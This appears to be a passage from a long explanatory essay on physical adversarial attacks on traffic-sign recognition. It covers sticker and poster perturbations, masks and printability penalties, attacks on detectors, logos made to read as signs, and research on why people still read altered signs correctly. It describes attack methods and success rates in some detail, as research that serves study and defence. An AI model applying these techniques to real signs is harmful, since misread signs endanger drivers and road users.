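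In expectation over transformation, the attacker makes many copies of the picture, each randomly rotated, resized, brightened or darkened. The attacker then searches for the single perturbation with the lowest average loss over all the copies.

A made-up example with the left-turn sign shows the difference. As before, a negative lead means the classifier reports a U-turn. With two classes, the loss for the answer "U-turn" is ln(1 + e^lead).

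| Pattern | Lead at 10 m | Lead at 20 m | Lead at 30 m | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.37 |

A search that used only the picture from 10 metres would select pattern A, which gives a U-turn confidence of 99.8% at that distance but fails at the other two. Averaging the loss over all three distances would lead the search to select pattern B, which gives a lower confidence at 10 metres but succeeds at every distance.

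In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used 1,000 pictures from GTSRB to compare their attack, which averages over transformations, with a strong standard attack that works on one picture at a time. Before any changes to the attacked pictures, the two attacks succeeded on 99.07% and 96.38% of them. After random changes of perspective, brightness and size, 89.75% of the standard attack's successes stopped working, compared with 3.6% of the averaging attack's. These tests were digital and did not involve printing or real cameras.

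### A mask, an average and a penalty for colours

A group from several American universities applied the same idea to real road signs. They described their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, in a 2017 preprint (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*) and revised it for a 2018 conference (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). In the conference version, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises a sum of three terms:

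λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the picture. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask erases it wherever the mask is zero, which confines the change to the areas where a sticker will go. Digital attacks usually change the whole picture, but someone with a sticker can't alter the trees behind the sign. The double bars stand for the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized, so a higher λ gives a fainter pattern.

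NPS, the non-printability score, is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. Sharif and colleagues had introduced it for patterned spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker measures its distance to every printable colour and multiplies these distances. If the colour is printable, one distance is zero and so is the product. The score is the sum of these products, so it is low when every colour in the pattern is close to a printable one.

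The last term is the average over many views. Each xᵢ is a different picture of the sign, f is the classifier, y* is the class the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that class. The function Tᵢ moves the perturbation along with the sign, so that a sticker tilts when the sign tilts.

In the preprint, the researchers averaged only over real photographs of the sign, using 34 of them for the poster attacks. For the conference version, they also cropped the photographs at random, changed their brightness and distorted them. They kept the real photographs because they thought artificial changes alone might miss subtle physical effects.

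The mask's position also matters. The researchers first tried stickers shaped like the words "LOVE HATE", meant to pass for graffiti. A separate calculation showed that the classifier depended heavily on a few small areas of the sign, and plain black and white rectangles over those areas worked better. According to Evtimov and colleagues, the reported success rates depended on both the formula and adjustments that the team made by hand to the stickers' size and material after early tests.

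### What the classifiers read

The researchers trained two classifiers on 32-by-32-pixel images. One, trained on 17 common American signs from the LISA dataset, reached 91% accuracy. The other, trained on the GTSRB dataset with American stop signs in place of the German ones, reached 95.7%. All the attacks were white-box and targeted.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, a team member held the sign in a mostly empty car park while a car approached from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at no more than 20 mph. A phone in the car filmed the approach, and the researchers used every tenth frame.

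A picture counted as a success only if the classifier chose the intended class and had read the plain sign correctly under the same conditions. The percentages appear in both versions, and the counts for the stop sign come from the preprint.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Intended reading | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, full-size poster | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 100% (15 of 15) | 100% (37 of 37) |
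| Stop, lettering stickers | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% (10 of 15) | – |
| Stop, rectangular stickers | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 100% (15 of 15) | 84.8% (28 of 33) |
| Stop, rectangular stickers | GTSRB | Speed Limit 80 | 80% (12 of 15) | 87.5% (28 of 32) |
| Right turn, poster with altered arrow | LISA | Stop | 73.33% (11 of 15) | – |

Two of these attacks failed mainly at close range. The lettering failed only when the camera was within 10 feet of the sign. In the drive-by tests of the rectangles, the classifiers correctly classified the sign as a stop sign only when the car was less than about 5 feet away, which is too late to brake. At every position from 20 feet outwards, the GTSRB classifier classified the sign as Speed Limit 80 with at least 95% confidence.

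These samples are small, though. If the 33 frames were independent, a success rate of 84.8% would be compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 93%. The frames came from two consecutive recordings of the same sign, so the real uncertainty is larger. The laboratory camera positions also cover only the end of a car's approach to the sign. By the preprint's estimate, a car at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to stop, which is more than the distance from the sign to the farthest camera position.

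The test on a right-turn sign is the closest of these to the left-turn example. The mask covered only the arrow on the yellow warning sign and made it look faded. The classifier misread the sign in all 15 pictures, as "stop" in 11, "added lane" in three and "yield" in one. (The preprint's text gives the share of "added lane" as 33.7%, but three out of 15 is 20%.) "Added lane" is also a warning sign, and the researchers suggested that warning signs look so similar that a small change is enough to make the classifier confuse them. Left-turn and U-turn signs would be similar in the same way.

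The classifier was unsure about all its answers for the right-turn sign. Its confidence in "stop" ranged from 13% to 52% and exceeded 50% only once, so software that discards doubtful readings would have ignored nearly all of them. The classifier had also learned the right-turn sign from only 70 pictures, compared with 500 for the stop sign.

### The dispute over cropping

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos that Evtimov and colleagues had published. Both detectors found stop signs altered with posters or stickers about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts and wrote that the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

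They blamed the difference on cropping. Evtimov and colleagues had cut the sign out of each frame and resized it before giving it to the classifier. If the crop follows the sign's edges closely, a sign at 5 metres and one at 20 metres fill the resized image the same way and differ only in sharpness. The crop also removes much of the effect of a slanted view. So a perturbation that seems to withstand changes in distance may only have to withstand some blur.

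Detectors don't place their boxes that precisely. A common test accepts a box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a box of the right size passes even when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The network inside the detector therefore receives the sticker in a different position from frame to frame, and Lu and colleagues expected this to disrupt the pattern. YOLO also uses the sign's surroundings and more detail of the sign than a 32-by-32-pixel picture can hold.

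Lu and colleagues also found the result puzzling in theory. If one pattern fools a network across a whole range of distances and angles, the network's errors must line up with changes of viewpoint, and they saw no reason to expect this. They thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the changes of viewpoint. Another possible explanation is that the pattern works from many viewpoints because the attacker searched specifically for one that does, which is the purpose of averaging.

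The October test also had a weakness. Evtimov and colleagues had designed their stickers against two small classifiers, and Lu and colleagues tried them on detectors with a different layout and different training. The stickers could have failed because detectors are harder to fool, or because perturbations often transfer poorly between networks. The two detectors had also been trained to recognize everyday objects rather than traffic signs, so they had no "Speed Limit 45" class. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

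Eykholt and colleagues answered the cropping argument in the conference version. They confirmed that they had controlled every crop by hand, then repeated the test of the rectangular stickers with partly random crops that kept at least most of the sign in the picture. The targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% for the LISA classifier and from 80% to 60% for the GTSRB one. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the rates were 90% and 100%. Careful cropping had therefore helped the attack but did not explain all of its success. The researchers gave no figure for a plain sign cropped in the same way, so some of these errors may have come from the crops themselves.

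### Attacks designed against detectors

Only an attack designed against a detector could settle whether detectors are harder to fool. In December 2017, three of the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, presented one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to calculate a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign", and kept the other 10 for checking and testing.

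Fooling the Faster R-CNN detector on one image took only a tiny change, and in one case the detector reported a vase. A pattern that worked across many views had to alter the sign heavily. The researchers made three such patterns, and all three reliably fooled the detector when inserted digitally into videos. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past. Two of the printed patterns fooled the detector only occasionally. The detector missed the sign with the third, most extreme pattern in the video, though the researchers noted that this sign also stood out poorly against a tree behind it.

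Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, criticised that sign as hard even for people to see, and presented a more controlled attack on the same detector. Many of the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes overlap, so the detector has several chances to recognise a single sign. If a change had a 90% chance of fooling the network on each region, independently of the others, it would fool the network on all of ten regions only 35% of the time. In practice, overlapping regions tend to fail together, but the attack still has to work on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over the regions as well as over random backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes.

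The researchers changed only the red part of the stop sign and left the white letters alone, so they could use a strong perturbation and people could still read "STOP". They designed some signs to be misread as a person or a sports ball, and others to be misread as anything but a stop sign. They made a stronger and a weaker version of each, and the stronger ones were easier for people to notice.

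In an indoor test at distances of 5 to 40 feet, the stronger "person" sign succeeded in 87% of cases. A case counted as a success if the detector's most confident answer was "person", with a confidence of at least 30%. Chen and colleagues also filmed the signs from a moving car and reported that the signs consistently fooled the detector. The attack was white-box, meaning it used access to the detector's network. An attack on a production car normally has to work without that access, and whether this one could remained an open question.

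*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that the original RP2 stickers were not strong enough to fool object detectors, and extends the method to produce stickers that are. In a disappearance attack, a poster or stickers make the detector ignore a stop sign. In a creation attack, stickers that people would ignore make it report a stop sign where there is none.

Lu and colleagues were right that the stickers of 2017 did not fool ordinary detectors and that fooling a classifier proves little about a full system. Eykholt and colleagues had shown that changes in distance and angle do not protect a classifier, but fooling detectors took new and stronger patterns. By the middle of 2018, those patterns had disproved Lu and colleagues' suspicion that no printed pattern could fool a detector from many viewpoints.

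*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, described the original altered signs as not currently dangerous to detectors, but listed newer attacks that did work on detectors. Another review, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), explained that attacks on detectors need large changes so that the camera can pick them up, and that such changes are very noticeable on a plain, uniform sign.

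### Easier ways to spoil a sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the altered stop signs as "far from subtle" and points out that an attacker who doesn't need to hide the change could use less effort and expertise by covering the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it down. Even without attackers, wind blows signs over and some junctions lack a stop sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to handle a missing sign safely.

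This objection is strong against attacks that only hide a sign, but it applies less well to targeted attacks. A car that handles a missing stop sign by driving carefully might still act on a speed limit of 80 that it reads with 99% confidence. Sticking a picture of a speed limit sign over the stop sign would have the same effect, but other drivers would see it and somebody would probably report it.

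The stickers have the advantage that people still see a stop sign and may leave it alone. Evtimov and colleagues assumed that passers-by would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, but acknowledged that confirming this might require a study with real observers.

Researchers kept using the stickers as a standard test long after the dispute. The code for choosing where to place the stickers is not public, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reuses the positions published for the stop sign.

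### Logos and blank discs read as signs

An attacker doesn't have to touch a traffic sign, because a softmax classifier with no "none of these" option assigns every image to one of its known classes. Sitawarin and colleagues exploited this in *Rogue Signs* and in a longer paper, *DARTS* (2018). Their system found circles in each frame, cropped them and passed them to a classifier trained on GTSRB. The system rejected any answer with low confidence.

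Such a system rarely accepts ordinary round logos as signs, because the classifier's output changes with the angle and the light, and its confidence is usually low. The classifier labelled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with 59% confidence, and the system rejected it. After a perturbation, the classifier labelled the same logo "stop" with 100% confidence. The researchers also drew a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!" on blank discs, using colours that made the classifier report a chosen sign.

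In the digital tests in *DARTS*, the classifier labeled 85.71% of 140 altered logos as the sign the attacker intended, but only 54.34% of 440 altered traffic signs. It may be easier to make the classifier mistake a logo for a chosen sign because the attacker doesn't have to overcome a correct answer that the classifier has learned well, though this explanation is a guess.

For the road test, Sitawarin and colleagues picked two signs of each type that had done well in simulation and printed them 30 inches wide. They drove towards them at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away and processed one frame in five. The two papers give slightly different success rates. The table also shows results for the altered images and the road videos on a second classifier, which the researchers had not used to design the attack.

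| Starting point | Drive-by, *Rogue Signs* | Drive-by, *DARTS* | Second classifier, digital | Second classifier, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 95.74% | 92.82% | 7.14% | 96.68% |
| Logo | 56.60% | 52.50% | 14.28% | 32.73% |
| Blank disc | 95.24% | 96.51% | 3.33% | 97.71% |

The last two columns differ greatly because they count different things. The digital figures cover all the altered images, most of which failed to transfer, while the drive-by figures cover only the best sign of each type. An attacker could also make hundreds of signs and use only the best, so the high figures describe a possible threat, but they are weak evidence of how well a typical altered sign would work. Both classifiers were also trained on the same pictures, which makes transfer easier.

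The drive-by rates exclude frames in which the system found no sign. If it had found a sign in only half the frames and misread 90% of those, the rate would still be 90%. The altered traffic signs were also speed limit signs meant to be misread as other speed limits, which are among the easiest signs to confuse.

These tests answer part of the cropping objection, because software cropped the signs from video taken from a moving car and the attack still worked. But the software looked only for circles, and a modern neural detector might have rejected some of the logos before they reached the classifier.

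### Signs that change with the viewing angle

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when tilted. The printer cuts two pictures into narrow strips, alternates the strips and covers them with a sheet of tiny lenses. Each lens directs the two pictures different ways, such as up and down, so which one a viewer sees depends on the angle. The researchers intended a driver and a camera at different heights to see different signs.

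The researchers mounted three such signs indoors and photographed them from 1.9 metres away. One showed "turn right" to a camera 1.5 metres above the floor and "turn left" to a camera at 0.8 metres. The classifier identified each picture correctly with 100% confidence. A person looking from the camera's position would read the same sign as the classifier, so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and training a classifier to resist perturbations would not help.

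The geometry is much less favourable on a road. With the lenses in this experiment, the two viewing directions had to differ by at least 12.5 degrees. At 10 metres from the sign, the driver's eyes and the camera would have to be about 2.2 metres apart. In most cars, a windscreen camera is within roughly half a metre of the driver's eyes, so the two would see different pictures only in the last 2.3 metres before the sign.

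## Why people still read the sign correctly

A lenticular sign can show a driver and a camera different pictures. With stickers, posters and pixel changes, both receive nearly the same picture, but only the network misreads it. To explain this, researchers since 2018 have studied how long people have to look, which parts of a picture they rely on, and which patterns networks use but people mostly ignore. The main experiments used photographs of animals and everyday objects, so applying their explanations to the arrow on a turn sign is an inference.

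### Very short glimpses

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people resist adversarial examples at all. The researchers showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns to interrupt further processing. The participants then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had calculated the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, some with an added layer that blurs a picture towards its edges as the human eye does. People could see the changes, which amounted to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, but a cat still looked like a cat.

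Any kind of noise might make people err more often, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same perturbation flipped upside down. On two networks that were not used to design the perturbations, the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers, while the original ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on photographs with the original perturbation than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

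Without a time limit, people generally identified the altered photographs correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback in the brain explains this. Their networks passed each picture forward through the layers once, whereas the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. A very short exposure leaves the brain little time to use them. They also thought it possible that people have weaknesses of their own that perturbations designed on forward-only networks don't exploit.

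A follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), found a small effect even when people could look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. In two of the three experiments, the photograph showed something other than the objects asked about. Each experiment had about 390 participants, and their choices matched those of the networks about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and larger ones had more effect. People therefore register something of the perturbation, but a slight preference between two nearly identical pictures is far from mistaking one object for another.

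A driver in town has about four seconds to read a left-turn sign, almost 70 times the exposure in the 2018 experiment. Even a half-second glance is eight times that exposure. Extra time helps a classifier much less, because it processes every frame with the same single forward pass and the sticker stays on the sign. But viewing time doesn't explain what people do with the extra time, or which parts of the arrow they use.

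### Texture and shape

Later in 2018, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested which visual cues people and networks rely on. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same pictures. The table leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

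| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks relied on texture largely because of their training pictures. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer helped identify it. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on images with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, though not blur. These distortions weren't designed to fool the network, so the improvement doesn't show that relying on shape would stop an attack.

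*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the result. It points out that the texture in the 2018 pictures also filled the background, which gave the networks more texture to use, and that many of the "textures" contained pieces of shape. The participants also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

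Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which breaks up the overall outline. With 36 smaller squares, which also break up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while the 20 human participants kept 76%. The researchers concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% in the 36-square test, so the weakness isn't inherent in the network's design.

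The texture explanation doesn't work for turn signs in its original form. A left-turn sign and a U-turn sign have the same flat, painted surface, so a classifier that relied only on texture could not tell them apart. But the committee of classifiers that won the 2011 contest misread almost none of the blue mandatory signs, most of which differ only in their symbols.

The network's reliance on local shape is a better explanation. If someone cut a left-turn sign into 36 squares and shuffled them, a few squares would still show parts of an arrowhead pointing left, and those might be enough for a network to classify the sign. A sticker over the arrowhead would then remove most of the network's evidence, while a person could still see the shaft bending to the left. This doesn't explain why the speckled pixel changes in early digital attacks fool a network, though, because they leave every part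 of the arrow in place.

### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for those pixel changes in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the right label but that people don't use. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy.

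The argument rests on a definition. Take two classes and let y be +1 for a left-turn sign and −1 for a U-turn sign. A feature f is any number calculated from the picture x. It is useful if its sign tends to match the class, and robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

useful: average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust: average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) is above zero

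In the following made-up example, a classifier adds up two useful features, and only the first is robust.

| Feature | Average on plain signs | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the arrow ends | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Faint pixel pattern | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Sum | 1.5 | −0.2 |

On an unmodified sign, the pixel pattern adds to the evidence for the correct class. An attack reverses the pattern, which then outweighs the arrow, so the classifier reads the sign as a U-turn. A person who uses only the arrow still reads "left", because the attack leaves the arrow's 0.7 in favour of "left" unchanged.

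To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

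In a harder version, each picture's new label depended on its old one, so every picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned what people see in those pictures would misclassify every ordinary photograph. The network trained on them still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned mostly from the small perturbations.

The same idea could explain why a perturbation made for one network can also fool another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for another network.

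Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. Another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one network's weights. A sticker that exploits a bug would probably fail on other networks.

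For the left-turn sign, the theory explains how a speckled pattern can change the classifier's reading without altering the arrow. It explains less about why people still read the sign correctly, because it uses human judgement as the standard without explaining it. The slight preference that Veerabadran and colleagues measured suggests that people respond to some of these patterns, but too weakly to override a clear arrow.

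Researchers disagree about whether people can also predict how a network will misread an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported that people often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image, even when it looks like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer, agreement fell to near chance. A driver who noticed odd speckles on a left-turn sign would probably not guess that they made the car read it as a U-turn sign.

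### Telling signs apart and understanding them

All these experiments concern pictures of objects, but signs are symbols designed to carry a meaning. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested how much a classifier depends on the way a symbol is drawn. They compared the current Austrian, proposed Austrian and German designs of 24 prohibition and warning signs. Software inserted the symbols into photographs of real signs and added rain, blur, noise and other defects. The three sets of pictures differed only in their symbols.

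Networks correctly classified 98.7% to 98.9% of signs in a design they were trained on, but 75% to 84% in a design they had not seen. A few signs accounted for most of the drop. Networks trained on the German symbols recognised only 1.13% of the current Austrian signs that ban lorries with trailers, and often misclassified them as a ban on all lorries. Maletzky and colleagues expected Austrian drivers to understand the German version at first sight, and German drivers to understand the Austrian one, but they did not test people.

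They then identified which pixels had contributed to the networks' answers. One Austrian sign uses three cars and an arrow to warn of drivers on the wrong side of a motorway. The networks relied on the two cars at the bottom and made no use of the third car and almost none of the arrow, because the two cars were enough to separate this sign from the other 23. The networks recognised the pedestrian-crossing sign by its zebra crossing in designs with bold stripes. In the current Austrian design, where the stripes are thin, they used the figure of the pedestrian instead.

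Such maps show which pixels mattered but don't prove why a network fails on another design. Maletzky and colleagues suspect that it fails because it only learns to tell a symbol apart from the others on its list, while people try to understand what the symbol means.

The study included no turn signs, but the same reasoning applies to them. A classifier trained on GTSRB might be able to distinguish "turn left ahead" from the other 42 signs by the arrowhead alone. If someone added a U-turn class, training would push the network to use the area where the two arrows differ, but would not require it to use the rest of the sign. A person who understands the arrow as a path can follow it from the bottom of the sign to the tip, and has several chances to notice which way it goes.

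### Training on shapes

If people recognise signs by their shapes, teaching a network shapes first might make it harder to fool. Shah tried this in a ten-week undergraduate project, reported in *Adversary ML Resilience in Autonomous Driving through Human Centered Perception Mechanisms* (2023). Some of the networks learned from 520 pictures of plain geometric shapes, in which an octagon stood for a stop sign and a circle for a speed limit. Shah then tested the networks on Russian road scenes with four classes: stop signs, speed limits, crossings and traffic lights. In the "altered" sets, half of the pictures had tape, graffiti or patches of light added.

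| Training pictures | Test pictures | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain signs | Plain signs | 0.92 |
| Plain shapes | Plain signs | 0.68 |
| Altered signs | Altered signs | 0.65 |
| Altered shapes | Altered signs | 0.41 |
| Plain signs | Altered signs | 0.37 |
| Plain shapes | Altered signs | 0.27 |

Each score combines computing efficiency, accuracy and a measure of generalisation in equal parts, so a fast network can score well despite many errors. On altered signs, networks trained on plain shapes did worst, and those trained on altered signs did much better than those given either kind of shape training. Shah nevertheless concluded that learning from shapes helped the networks generalise.

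With so few pictures and a mixed score, this is weak evidence about shape training in general. It is even weaker evidence about turn signs, since left-turn and U-turn signs usually have the same outline. Shah also randomly rotated the pictures by up to 90 degrees when preparing them, which doesn't change an octagon's shape but can leave a left arrow pointing straight ahead.

### What a driver knows besides the picture

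Drivers also know beforehand that official signs use a few plain symbols and that an arrow stands for a path. No sign they have learned has grey speckles or black rectangles, so they can dismiss these marks as dirt or damage. A classifier has not learned to dismiss them unless its training pictures included dirty and damaged signs.

This knowledge protects people only while the symbol itself is intact. If tape extended the tip of a left-turn arrow downwards, drivers would probably read it as a U-turn too. People still disagree about whether a 35 speed limit sign that researchers altered with tape would also fool a person.

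Drivers can also check a sign against the road. If there is a side road on the left and no opening in the central strip, they have good reason to doubt a U-turn sign. A classifier that receives only the cropped sign can't make this check.

The surroundings can't be the main reason people read altered signs correctly, though. The volunteers in the 2011 contest read nearly all the signs without seeing any surroundings. The road layout probably matters most when distance, glare or dirt makes the sign hard to read.

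Drivers may also expect an altered sign to have an ordinary cause. Evtimov and colleagues assumed that passers-by would take their stickers for vandalism. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 online survey of 100 car owners in the United States, which Zhang, Chen and Xiong reported in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*. Fifty-seven watched a simulated car overshoot an altered stop sign, and the other 43 watched one drive over a patch of imitation dirt, which made it swerve into an oncoming lorry.

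On average, neither group believed somebody had caused the error on purpose. Zhang and colleagues think participants drew on their driving experience and thought of other causes, such as ice or water on the road. The survey included no question about whether the stop sign looked vandalised or, as in studies of worn signs, how natural it looked. It therefore supports the general idea that people look for everyday explanations, but not the specific assumption about stickers.

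### Whether newer models see more like people

Many systems built since the 2018 experiments are vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. Models trained this way came closest to human behaviour in the shuffling tests by Burgert and colleagues. The 2025 review *Illusions in Humans and AI* found that such models increasingly match people's judgements of visual illusions, but that language still biases their answers.

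An experiment from November 2026 shows how a model can give the same answer as people for a different reason. In the Watanabe illusion, a slanted line inside a circle points at the top dot in a column of 11, but people see it pointing at a dot near the middle. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* compared 131 people with five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that all five models erred in the same direction as the people.

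The researchers were able to examine the inner workings of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its vision component represented the line's angle and the correct dot six to eight times more accurately than its answers did. The error arose in the last layers of the language component. Asking the model to reason step by step, or telling it the name of the illusion, did not correct the error. A model that makes the same mistakes as people may therefore still process pictures quite differently.

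Other comparisons of models with people give mixed results. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested whether 15 vision components and 30 larger models group the elements of a picture as people do. Some of the closed commercial models were both accurate and humanlike, but many were not. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared 162 models with people on matching colours to words, and many models made more errors than the human baseline.

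*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that a simpler change, removing fine detail from pictures, also brings models' answers closer to people's. This would fit the idea that networks use faint patterns that people ignore. On a road sign, however, a blur strong enough to remove a perturbation might also remove the tip of a distant arrow.

The same paper warns against relying on the usual measure of shape preference, which ignores pictures where a model chose neither the shape nor the texture. A model that named the shape in ten of the 1,280 pictures from 2018 and gave unrelated answers for the rest would get a perfect score. These comparisons also used illusions, colours and everyday objects, so a model can come closer to people on all of them and still misread a left-turn sign with a sticker on it.

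### Reading the sign and judging the car

A person who reads an altered sign correctly may still be wrong about how a self-driving car would classify it. Before showing the videos, Zhang and colleagues asked their 100 participants about still pictures of a plain and an altered stop sign, and of a clean and a dirty road. For each picture, participants rated their agreement, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), with statements such as that the picture shows a stop sign or that the AI in a self-driving car would classify it as one.

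In both scenes, participants gave the altered pictures lower ratings than the plain ones, so they noticed the changes. They trusted the AI less than themselves to recognise the altered stop sign. Even so, their average ratings of the AI on the altered pictures stayed above 4, the middle of the scale. They leaned towards expecting the car to handle the changes, and their answers about whether it would drive safely leaned the same way.

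A larger study found even less awareness of the danger. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166, excluding those who had no driving licence, failed attention checks or appeared to have used software to answer. The study used two pictures of each of 11 American signs, including "keep right" and "roundabout". Each picture appeared in four versions: unaltered, with almost invisible pixel changes, with a more visible perturbation, and with its pixels scrambled.

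Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the picture showed the named sign and that current AI technology would classify it as that sign. Both ratings again ran from 1 to 7, and the averages below combine them.

| Version of the sign | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.16 |
| Nearly invisible pixel changes | 6.16 |
| Visible perturbation | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.54 |

Participants rated the attacked signs as no harder to recognise than the plain ones. They rated the AI slightly lower than themselves, 5.18 against 5.33 across all four versions, but this gap did not differ significantly between versions. They apparently expected the AI to succeed when a sign looked readable to them and to fail when it did not, as with the scrambled pictures. People who trusted AI more in general also rated its sign reading higher.

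Each statement already contained the sign's correct name, so the study measured how sure people felt, not whether they could name a sign without help. The low ratings for scrambled pictures suggest that participants weren't simply agreeing with everything. Garcia and colleagues also assumed, from earlier research, that AI would misread every attacked sign. They did not run a classifier on their pictures, and they did not define "current AI technology". A production car might read some of those signs correctly. If so, participants overestimated the technology less than the study implies.

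The misjudgement matters most in cars that need a human to supervise them. A driver who sees an ordinary left-turn sign has no reason to suspect that the car has read it as a U-turn sign, and may notice only when the car keeps turning past the side road. Participants in the survey by Zhang and colleagues wanted warnings and explanations from the AI to help them take over safely. If the car displayed its reading of each turn sign, as many cars already do with speed limits, the driver could at least compare that reading with the real sign.

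## Tests on production cars

Since 2019, several groups have measured how well production cars read altered signs, which the people in those surveys could only guess.

A production car is harder to test than a classifier that researchers built themselves. They can't see the neural network's scores, only what appears on the dashboard or passes through the car's internal data network. So they usually design the modified sign to fool a neural network of their own and rely on it fooling the car's as well. Each attempt also requires driving past a sign, which keeps the samples small.

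### Printed speed signs on a desert test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues described what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They worked for Harman, a car electronics supplier. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems then could recognize no others. Their own classifiers, trained on the speed limit signs in GTSRB, identified about 98% of unmodified signs correctly.

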